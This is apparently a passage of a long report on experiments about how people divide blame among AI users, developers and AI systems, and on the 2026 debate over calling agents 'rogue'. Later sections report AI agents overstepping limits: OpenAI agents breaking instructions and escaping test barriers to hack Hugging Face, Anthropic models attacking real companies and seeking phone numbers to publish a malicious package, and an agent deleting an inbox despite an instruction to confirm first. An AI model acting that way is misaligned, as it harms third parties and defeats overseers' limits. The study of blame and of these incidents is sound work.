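*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the incidents of 2026, five online studies with British and American adults. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. The fifty people who read this version gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Henry 45. They also thought the AI had contributed more to the loss and was better able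 to foresee it.

The second study, with about 160 people, compared three versions of the story. In one, Henry explicitly orders the AI to hack the bank. Another is the basic story. In the third, Henry only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI sets itself the goal of getting some. Two later studies, with about 160 people each, added a careless developer or described the AI as two components.

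| What participants read | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| Same, and the developer knew the AI could plan attacks on banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| Same, and the developer skipped adequate safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Same as the basic story, but the AI is a language model plus a tool that acts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not mentioned |
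| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |

The path model explains the largest difference in the table. Henry gets most of the blame when he intended the crime, and the AI gets more when only the AI chose it. The model explains the last row less well, where Henry still scores 49 although he asked for nothing. Participants may really have blamed him, or they may have put the slider near the middle because they weren't sure how much to blame him.

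In the version where the AI chose the method, adding the developer lowered Henry's rating from 50 to 36, even though the longer story also made him look worse. He left the AI unsupervised and went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. Participants apparently thought the company's failure to test mattered much more.

These are separate ratings, so they needn't add up to 100, but when a jury has to divide fault into percentages, those must. If jurors divided fault in proportion to these ratings, Henry's share would fall from 40% to 19% once they heard about the developer. The AI's share would fall from 60% to 37%, even though its rating barely changed, and the developer would get 44%.

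Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces blame for the user but not for the AI. The claim about the user, Henry, has some support, although the 13-point fall in his blame only just reached statistical significance and the comparison is between people in two different studies. The claim about the AI is weaker because its blame rating also fell, by 5 points, and the researchers' test found no significant difference between the two changes.

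The developer's rating was similar whether it had found the danger and released the AI anyway (78) or had never tested it properly (82). Hacking law treats those two developers very differently, because the first knew something that the second only should have known. Participants may not care much about that distinction. But Henry was a criminal in the first story and an ordinary user in the second, so the developer may have received less blame in the first because Henry was guilty and more in the second because he was innocent.

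Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool lowered Henry's rating further, to 28. Many real agents, including the one at PocketOS, have this structure. A user's defence lawyer would therefore have good reason to explain the product's components to a jury at length.

Carro and Lagnado also present their results as evidence against a responsibility gap, since participants kept blaming humans. But people's willingness to blame someone doesn't show that the person deserves it. The story participants read also included a developer who had plainly done something wrong.

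### Guilty minds and warning devices

People who blame a machine may believe that it has something like a guilty mind, or they may just be using the word "blame" loosely. Stuart and Kneer tested this with 513 participants, who read about a human, a group or an AI-driven robot that knowingly took a risk of causing substantial harm. The harm occurred in only some versions. Participants rated how wrong the act was, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it had been reckless or had wanted to do harm.

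The ratings were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent. Participants also had the option of saying that the robot "knew" about the risk only metaphorically, but they were unwilling to take it. So jurors who read that an OpenAI agent had called its own attack "arguably unauthorized" might well treat the remark as evidence of guilty knowledge, although liability under hacking statutes depends on what a person or company knew.

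Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that people blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. They suggest that once somebody has suffered, people sense a danger that the responsible humans will escape blame. That may be right, but a lower rating for the robot doesn't show who received the rest of the blame.

The software in these stories makes decisions. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) instead studied an AI assistant that only warns a driver, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The scenarios varied whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed. The 746 participants rated each party's responsibility from −100 (definitely not responsible) to 100 (definitely responsible).

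After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, people rated the active assistant 137 points more responsible than the inactive one, and about as responsible as the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

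Longin and colleagues then gave the crash stories to 194 other people, with a warning device that didn't use AI. When the device was active, its rating did not rise, and the driver's rating fell by 17 points, but this drop was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The AI and non-AI devices therefore differed more clearly in how people rated them than in how far people excused the driver.

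Participants described the AI assistant as a tool too, but still held it partly responsible. Under American agency law, the people using a program answer for it because it is a tool, but ordinary people don't seem to think that one follows from the other. They were not exactly condemning the assistant, however. A 47-point rise on this scale can mean only that people disagreed less strongly that it was responsible, and Longin and colleagues summarize the ratings by saying that the active assistant was "praised but not blamed".

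### The same mistake by a person and a machine

When an agent exceeds its permissions, a person was often supposed to be supervising it. Shared driving has the same structure, and Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, with American samples of 786, 779 and 973 people. In their main stories, each car had a primary driver and a supervising driver who could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story.

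In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the supervising driver wrongly swerved. People blamed the driver who made the mistake, and it hardly mattered whether that driver was the human or the machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the supervising driver failed to swerve away, so both were at fault. People then clearly blamed the human more than the machine.

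The table compares people and machines in the same position. Each driver shares the car with a driver of the other kind, and the ratings for drivers combine blame with causal responsibility. The last two rows come from Carro and Lagnado, who also swapped the roles in their bank story, so that an AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

| Position | Human | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
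| Supervising driver who wrongly swerves | 87 | 84 | Awad and colleagues |
| Supervising driver who misses the main driver's mistake | 73 | 53 | Awad and colleagues |
| Main driver whose mistake the supervisor misses | 78 | 57 | Awad and colleagues |
| Obeys an order to hack a bank | 87 | 47 | Carro and Lagnado |
| Hears only "generate money" and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 | Carro and Lagnado |

In the driving results, the machine got less blame even when it was supervising and the human was driving, so the human's duty to catch the machine's errors can't fully explain the difference. Participants also rated both drivers as about equally competent. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that people may be unsure what blaming a machine means.

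The effect disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and where participants may not have agreed about which choice was the mistake. The published version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, it drew on almost 5,000 respondents, who again blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars.

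*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found a different result in three studies with 628 people. Participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. They put more blame on the one that violated a norm than on the one that conformed, and the size of that difference did not depend on whether the violator was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

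The two findings may be compatible. Awad's drivers shared one task, and one was there to correct the other, whereas Meier's acted separately. If that explains the difference, Awad's result is the better guide to a coding agent whose user approves its commands, and Meier's is the better guide to an agent that runs overnight unsupervised. Nobody has shown that it does, though, and the bank story counts slightly against it. Henry and the AI each chose to hack the bank unsupervised, yet the AI got 20 points less blame.

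Stuart and Kneer's review includes two experiments in which people instead blamed automated drivers more than human ones for the same accident, possibly because they could sympathise with a human. Across the studies, the results show fairly consistently that people will blame machines and that breaking a norm matters a lot. The results differ on whether a machine gets less blame than a person for the same act, and this seems to depend on the type of task and on who else was involved.

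### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system and protect its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and its other readings suggested that there was too much, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. Elish objects that the coverage singled out the operators while the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices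 got much less attention, but doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In Awad's results, a human supervisor's blame rating was almost the same whether the driver was a machine (73) or another human (74). The machine driver got 57, less than a human driver, but the supervisor didn't absorb the difference, so the results aren't good evidence for a moral crumple zone. A jury's percentages must total 100, however, so a smaller share for the machine would mean a larger one for the supervisor. If a jury divided blame in proportion to these ratings, the supervisor's share would be 50% with a human driver and 56% with a machine.

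Elish's idea also requires that the person had little control, whereas Awad's supervisor could have swerved. The passenger in a fully automated car is a better test, because the passenger could do nothing. Passengers scored about 30 in the second study, which seems unfair, but the makers of ordinary cars scored between 18 and 36 for crashes that were entirely the human driver's fault. People may give ratings of around 30 to anyone the researchers ask about.

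Carro and Lagnado's fourth study goes against the crumple zone idea. Henry was the nearest human and had left the AI unattended, but his blame rating was 36 and the distant developer's was 82. One difference is that Henry was an ordinary customer, while Elish's operators had a professional duty to watch the machine. Another is that participants read about the developer's failure in the same paragraph as Henry's shopping trip, whereas after a real accident, the operator's mistake is often public within days and the company's may take months to come out, if it ever does. Henry's rating was higher when the story left the developer out, as one would expect if crumple zones depend partly on missing information.

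PocketOS avoided some of the blame because Crane told the story himself and explained at length what he thought Cursor and Railway had done wrong. An employee who had left the token in the file and had no audience on X might have fared much worse.

Rules about who can bear fault may have a similar effect. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors allocate fault before and after the AI is removed from the parties they can blame, and relates what it calls "blame leakage" to Elish's idea. Suppose jurors would assign 40% of the fault to an agent, 28% to its deployer and 32% to a claimant who kept poor backups, but the law doesn't let them blame the agent. If they divide the agent's 40% between the other two in proportion to their existing shares, the deployer ends up with 47% and the claimant with 53%. California would still let the claimant recover 47% of the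 loss, but a state that bars claims by people who were mostly at fault would award nothing. If the jurors instead moved the whole 40% to the deployer, the claimant would recover 68%. A ban on blaming the AI can therefore help or hurt victims, depending on who jurors think should take its share.

### What the British public thinks about the testing incidents

In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for such incidents.

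| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

Only one person in seven chose the engineers, the obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone here, although 21% of people over 65 did. All age groups were about equally likely to name the company.

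The first answer combines building an AI with deploying it. That fits the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI did both, but not AISI's tests or the PocketOS deletion, where the organisation running the agent hadn't built it. Respondents who blamed the developer and those who blamed the deployer would have given the same answer, so the 56% can't show how people would divide responsibility between the two. The AI itself wasn't among the answers, so the poll also can't show how many people would have blamed it.

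YouGov also asked about remedies: 64% of respondents said companies should be legally liable for damage their AI causes, 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, and only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. The 64% presumably includes both people who would hold companies liable only for negligence and people who favour strict liability.

The form of a question also affects experimental results. *The Double Standard of Ownership* points out that people who rate two parties together may compare them, while people who can rate only one may focus on it because they have no other target. Nearly all the ratings in this section come from people who judged several parties at once. Someone who reads just a headline about a "rogue" agent has only one party to judge, and may blame the agent more than participants who also read about its developer.

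Some studies also change several details at once between versions of a story. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, randomly assigned 300 adults to one of three stories about an AI-assisted legal decision. The stories differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could step in. This design can show that the combined changes affect perceived responsibility, but not which of them does. Carro and Lagnado's developer stories have a milder form of the same problem, because they also changed what Henry did.

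Even a perfectly controlled vignette may leave out a distinctive feature of exceeded permissions, an explicit rule limiting what the software may do. Henry never asks the AI to hack a bank, but he never forbids it either, whereas the agents at PocketOS and OpenAI both had rules to follow. Such a rule can be a reason to blame its author less or to blame them more. An experiment could test which effect it has on ordinary people by adding one sentence to Henry's request that forbids hacking.

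Participants also learn at the outset what happened and who did it, but the public usually doesn't. Readers of Hugging Face's first disclosure, for example, would probably have blamed a criminal hacker.

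## Experiments on how descriptions of a machine change blame

Most people learn about an incident from a headline or a company statement, so the wording could affect whom they blame. An August article in Fortune (2026) criticised metaphors such as "going rogue" because they may add to the confusion they are meant to reduce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more specific concern, also held by Wasserziehr, that humanising software helps companies evade blame.

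That worry combines three claims: a label can make a machine seem to have a mind, people blame a machine more if it seems to have a mind, and people who blame the machine more blame the humans behind it less. Each claim could be true without the next. The third matters most to companies and victims, but it has the weakest evidence.

Psychologists usually divide a perceived mind into two parts. *Agency* is the capacity to plan, choose and control oneself, and *experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain or pleasure.

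### "Autonomous robots" and "machines"

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave British and North American adults short accounts of accidents and varied only the name of the machine. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a nearby machine moving a sharp metal rod impales the worker's shoulder. Some participants read that it was "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was "a fabrication machine". Each participant read eight of the 24 accounts, four about robots and four about machines, and rated the machine's agency and blame on seven-point scales.

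In the first experiment, with 145 people, the robot label raised ratings of agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. In the second, with 143 people, it raised them by 0.30 and 0.35. These effects are statistically reliable but small, about a twentieth of the scale. Participants in the second experiment also rated the machine's experience, meaning its capacity to feel, as close to zero under either label. They still blamed machines that they thought felt little or nothing, although Sparrow argued that only something that can suffer can be punished.

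Dawtry and Callan think the label raises blame because it makes the machine seem to have more agency. In the first experiment, each extra point of agency went with 0.57 more points of blame, so agency would account for

0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.15

of the 0.29-point rise, or about half. In the second experiment it accounts for slightly less than half. Some of the rest may have a simpler explanation. "Autonomous" tells the reader that nobody was steering, which is a fact about the accident and a fair reason to look harder at the machine.

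The third experiment varied a robot's abilities instead of its label. The 282 participants read about a military robot that fired its gun during a raid and killed a girl. When the description gave the robot more advanced abilities, its agency rating rose from 3.15 to 4.24 and its blame rating from 2.95 to 3.53. This supports the claim that people blame a machine more when it appears to have more agency, although the descriptions also differed in how closely a human oversaw the robot.

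The descriptions did not clearly reduce the blame placed on people in the stories. In the first experiment, participants also rated a manager responsible for safety, and the label changed the manager's blame by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), so a fall of more than about a tenth of a point is unlikely. In the military story, the commanding officer's rating was 5.03 with the simpler robot and 5.02 with the advanced one. The operator's rating fell from 4.90 to 4.73, which could easily be chance.

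### An AI with a name and hobbies

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, predicted that people would be excused and found some support for this in two of three studies.

In the first study, 180 people read stories inspired by real incidents, such as one in which photo software labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated how much mind the AI had on a seven-point scale, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with a share 3.8 percentage points higher for the AI and 3.0 points lower for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares were not significantly lower. Everyone read the same descriptions, though, so people who see minds in software may differ from others in some way that also leads them to hold companies less responsible.

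Joo then varied how a story about unfair distribution of Covid vaccines described the AI. One version called it "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog, while the other mentioned only an AI. The 163 participants rated Tay's mind at 3.0 and the plain AI's at 2.3, and they blamed Tay about 0.7 points more, again out of seven. This time they rated each party separately instead of dividing a total, and blame for the company, the programmer and the government did not fall. If anything, it rose, though not significantly.

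In the third study's scenario, an AI showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. Some of the 101 participants were told that the AI was "Tony", a guitar-playing "fun-loving guy" who could "make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100% of the blame, and this time the description raised the AI's share and lowered the company's.

That last result is fragile. The p-values were .04 for the AI and .045 for the company, and Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would give about .08 and .09, above the usual threshold of .05. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI because Joo had predicted that its blame would rise. It is harder to defend for the company because the original hypothesis didn't say which party would benefit, although the first study had since suggested it would be the company. The company still received more blame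 than the AI, even when the AI was Tony.

### What a fixed total does to the numbers

The company's share of responsibility fell when the shares had to add up to 100%, but its blame did not fall when participants rated each party separately. Arithmetic alone could produce this difference if people privately blame each party on a scale from 0 to 100 and then convert those judgements into shares when asked.

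| Description of the AI | Blame for AI | Blame for company | Blame for programmer | Company's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| With a persona, people blamed as before | 40 | 50 | 30 | 42% |
| With a persona, people blamed slightly more | 40 | 55 | 33 | 43% |

In the second row, people blame the company as much as before, but its share is eight points lower because the total has grown. In the third row, they blame the company more than before, and its share still falls. The programmer's share also falls, from 30% to 25% in the second row, but the company's falls further because it was larger to begin with. If the same was true in Joo's studies, it could partly explain why only the drop in the company's share was large enough to detect.

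Joo suggests that people may find it hard to distinguish the parties' roles when they can rate each one freely. That is possible, and a study of 163 people could miss a modest fall in blame. But Dawtry and Callan also used separate ratings, and their narrow interval for the manager is better evidence that a label can raise blame for a machine without reducing anyone else's.

Shares still matter when there is a fixed amount to divide, as there is when a court orders compensation. To find out whether people have been excused by more than the arithmetic requires, a researcher can calculate what each party's share would be if its size relative to the other people's stayed the same:

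expected share = old share × (100 − AI's new share) / (100 − AI's old share)

In the table's second row, the AI's share rises from 20% to 33.3%, so the company's expected share is 50 × 66.7/80, or 42%, which matches its actual share. Only a share below 42% would suggest that the persona had made people more lenient towards the company in particular.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* makes the same comparison in reverse by removing the AI. Just over a third of its mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI in at least one of two stories. Three of them initially assigned identical percentages of fault for a leaked manuscript.

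| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another raised everyone else's share in proportion, so the victim and user gained a little. The third cut the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's, which proportional rescaling can't explain. Of the 97 responses that blamed an AI, 71 moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both. But the victim or user received clearly more than rescaling would give them in only 26 of the 95 responses for which this could be calculated. The raw percentages therefore overstate how often blame really shifts towards them.

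The same jurors' answers give a reason to doubt that people blame a machine only because they see a mind in it. The jurors also rated how much agency and experience the AI systems in their daily lives had, and each rating correlated at most weakly with the fault they assigned (0.12 and 0.11, both statistically compatible with zero). This test is imperfect because the AI in a story may seem different from the AI systems a juror uses. But the jurors' explanations are consistent with this result. One juror gave 65% of the fault to software that had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", which describes the software's conduct without mentioning a mind.

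### An art program as a tool or an agent

A description can also move responsibility from one person to another. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500. The art collective behind it had told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art", although it had chosen, printed and marketed the picture itself, and other people had written the code. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether such descriptions affect who gets credit or blame.

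The main experiment had 320 participants. In one version of the story, an artist named Alice uses ImageBrush, "a tool that humans use to make art". In the other, Alice collaborates with SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks". The picture either sells for $400,000 or breaks copyright law and incurs a $400,000 fine. Participants rated the responsibility of the program, Alice, the technologist who created the program, the curator who chose the picture, and the crowd who had uploaded the source images.

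When the program was SARA, participants held both it and the technologist more responsible, and Alice less. The result was similar whether the outcome was good or bad. Participants rated each party separately, so the shift can't be a side effect of ratings having to add up to a fixed total. They also divided the $400,000 among the four human parties, and there too the technologist's share rose while Alice's fell. The program wasn't eligible for any of the money, so it couldn't take anyone's share.

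Alice resembles the user of a coding agent, and the technologist resembles its developer. If the finding carries over, describing software as an independent agent would shift blame from its user to its developer, the opposite of what critics of the word "rogue" fear. A deployer that gave the agent its credentials could receive more blame or less, since it has something in common with both.

However, the two versions differ in more than vocabulary. Alice plans the picture herself in the tool version, while SARA plans it in the other. Participants would reasonably give Alice less credit when she does less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of human-like language from the effect of what the program does.

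In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave 127 people similar descriptions of the program and measured how human-like each person thought it was. Those who saw it as more human-like rated its responsibility at 4.75 out of 7, compared with 3.03 for the others. They also gave more responsibility to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist, so seeing the program as human-like did not by itself lead them to excuse anyone.

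### Human-like descriptions and trust

Epstein and colleagues describe a 2014 driving-simulator study by Adam Waytz and others, in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human name and voice. Those features also affected how responsible people held the car for its mistakes. Adding a voice changes the product itself, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a journalist describes the same product in different words.

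Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as “trustworthy” or “reliable”*, came closer to changing only a word. They had 478 people read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three stories that used the same term for driving assistants. People who read "trustworthy" thought the technology was more benevolent and easier to use, but the two groups blamed it about equally, with average ratings of 3.50 and 3.52 out of 5. This result may not apply to "rogue", which is an accusation rather than praise.

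Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the largest of these experiments. They asked 718 Americans to read several pages of articles that described language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or plainer language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive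 about the user and the AI.

This is good evidence that reading human-like descriptions of AI once does not change how people assign responsibility in general. It is weaker evidence about headlines, because the descriptions appeared in background articles and not in the accounts of the harm. Rankings can also miss large changes in blame if the order of the parties stays the same. A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but the evidence still favoured little or no change in how they ranked users and developers, so perhaps few texts of any kind would have changed those rankings.

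### "Rogue", broken permissions and known facts

No published experiment seems to have compared "rogue" with "malfunction" or "glitch" while keeping the facts the same. Epstein and colleagues compared "tool" with "agent", but also changed what the program did. None of these experiments describes software that breaks an explicit limit on what it may do. Carro and Lagnado's bank story comes close, because the AI chooses an illegal method by itself, but they varied who did what, not what the story called the AI. The mock jurors' story about deleted business data is closer to PocketOS, but it also had only one wording.

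An explicit rule might make the label matter less. Meier and colleagues found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine, so readers who know that the software broke a rule may not need a label to suggest it. But the rule could also make the label matter more, because "rogue" implies that the software defied limits somebody had set, while "malfunction" implies that the product was faulty, which suggests that its maker is to blame.

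Most of these experiments also gave participants only a few sentences about the harm, so they had little besides the label to judge by. The best evidence that wording can matter to better-informed people comes from research that didn't involve AI. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) told 236 students about a restaurant fire that began when a diner's napkin touched a candle. Some read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more (4.8 against 4.0 out of 7) and would have made her pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* repeated the fire experiments in English and Croatian, and later researchers treat the finding as confirmed.

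Fausey and Boroditsky then used an event that nearly all their participants already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some of the 589 participants only read an account of it, and others also watched the video. They divided 100% of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39% when the account said that he "tore part of the bodice" and 30% when it said that "part of the bodice tore". Watching the video made no detectable difference to the effect of the wording.

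Almost all the blame that Timberlake avoided went to chance, and Jackson's share hardly changed. If people judge software similarly, "glitch" might protect a company better than "rogue" does, because "glitch" suggests that nobody did anything. A six-second video also can't show whether Timberlake meant to expose Jackson, so viewers had to guess, and the wording may have influenced them. Someone who knows that OpenAI restarted its tests after its agents had taken control of an internal service has less to guess about. No experiment has shown whether "rogue" would still affect whom that person blames.

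## The public dispute over "rogue", "glitch" and "user error"

Academics, officials and journalists argued about the word "rogue" for much of 2026, without experiments to settle the matter. The terms they used differ in who or what they imply is to blame.

| Blame falls on | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | "rogue", "escaped", "broke out" | Headlines about OpenAI's agents |
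| Chance | "glitch", "bug" | Amazon's explanation of a cloud outage in October 2025 |
| The nearest human | "user error", "misuse" | Amazon's explanation of an outage in December 2025 |
| The maker | "defect", "inadequate safeguards" | California's lawsuit against OpenAI |

"Tool" and "normal accident" are harder to place. Calling the machine a tool implies that it did nothing by itself, so blame passes to whoever was using it, who may or may not be the maker. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized "normal accident" in the 1980s as a term for disasters in which several small faults combine in ways nobody expected. He thought some systems were so prone to these accidents that nobody should build them, although the phrase sounds as if it blames chance. Some writers mix the categories, as in the title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*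 (2026).

### Bugs, anomalies and Autopilot

In a 1988 essay, *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed that programmers call bugs errors. "Bug" suggests that something crept in while the programmer wasn't looking, which in his view "disguises that the error is the programmer's own creation". He added that calling a bug an error makes it clear that a program with even one is wrong, not almost correct.

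Dijkstra's advice assumes that somebody wrote a faulty line of code, but no such line sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The errors people made there were decisions about training, testing and supervision, and calling the agents' behaviour an "error" wouldn't identify any of those decisions.

"Bug" can also clear people of blame. The word sounds evasive coming from a programmer, but it can be an admission when the alternative is to blame the user. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, because accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. They needed the Post Office to admit that Horizon had bugs. In 2013 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked her husband for a "non-emotive word" for bugs and glitches, and he suggested "exception" or "anomaly".

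A product's name can affect blame before anything goes wrong. Tesla called its driving assistant "Autopilot" while telling drivers to stay ready to take over. In a 2019 survey by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system of that name, compared with no more than a third for any of four rival names. Critics objected that the name encouraged drivers to rely on the car and that Tesla then held them responsible for doing so. California's motor vehicle regulator ruled in December 2025 that the name was misleading, and Tesla stopped using it in its marketing there in early 2026.

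### Seth, Crawford and Ferguson

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, became one of the best-known critics of the word "rogue" in August 2026. Ahmed quotes his Bluesky post, which argued that phrases like "going rogue" make "the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Seth's point was about safety, and Ahmed added that such language is convenient for AI companies, because human responsibility "dissipates" if the public thinks agents act autonomously.

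Seth also told the BBC that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The record mostly supports him. "Rogue" suggests that an agent defied a limit, and here nobody had stated one. Anthropic had put no limits on where its models could look for the text they had to retrieve. It told them, falsely, that they had no internet access, but it didn't tell them to stay off the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which updates Anthropic's advice to outside testers, recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

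The word "exactly" goes too far, though. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious package, and a phone number to get the account, so it tried several ways of getting money for a number, which nobody had told it to do. At the end of August, some weeks after Seth spoke, Anthropic said its preliminary investigation pointed to two failures in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal.

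Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" circulated widely in the same debate, but she used it in March, before anyone knew about the summer's intrusions. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she defined the phrase at a trade fair in Barcelona as companies saying "I don't know. I mean, the algorithm did it". She was discussing the past decade of the technology industry, not the word "rogue".

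Crawford had been talking about Summer Yue, the Meta director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox. Yue had told it to "confirm before acting". The agent had behaved on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it stopped following the instruction. Crawford's phrase is an odd fit for the case, because Yue called the deletion her own "rookie mistake" instead of saying that the algorithm did it, even though the software had ignored an explicit limit. Crawford proposed an end-to-end audit of everyone involved, which would at least have examined why the limit failed.

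The most powerful critic was Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him saying he would resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they "break loose". He said the audit trails in many of these cases showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared the episodes to a joke about a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does.

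The joke doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents broke their instructions. OpenAI described the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying that, but METR's reading of the transcripts supports it.

Ferguson also said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. OpenAI both made the hammer and wielded it, so the comparison puts the blame on the developer. At PocketOS it would put the blame on Crane's company rather than on Cursor or Anthropic. Calling software a "tool" can also protect its developer. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and under his chairmanship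 the agency later cancelled the order. The word "tool" also helped Perplexity in its appeal against Amazon.

### What the companies wrote and what the headlines said

OpenAI's first account of the intrusion doesn't use the word "rogue", which counts against the view that the word is the companies' excuse. OpenAI published the account on 21 July under the heading "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The next day the German broadcaster DW ran a story by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which attributed the word to OpenAI in its headline and first sentence. An Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, also referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". Other journalists didn't use the word, and Axios's headline said that one of OpenAI's models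 had caused the breach.

OpenAI's wording still drew attention to the models. Its heading presented the company as a partner in solving the problem and omitted who had caused it. The statement described the models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths", terms that might also describe an overworked employee. It did disclose that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. By late August, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed gaps in its own monitoring and escalation.

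Anthropic attributed its incidents to a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", which describe a human mistake without saying who made it. It also denied that Claude had deliberately tried to escape, although it wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped". The incidents did differ, since only OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, nevertheless reported Anthropic as saying that its models "broke out" of their environment. That wording puts less blame on the staff than Anthropic's own account did, because it implies that the models overcame precautions someone had taken.

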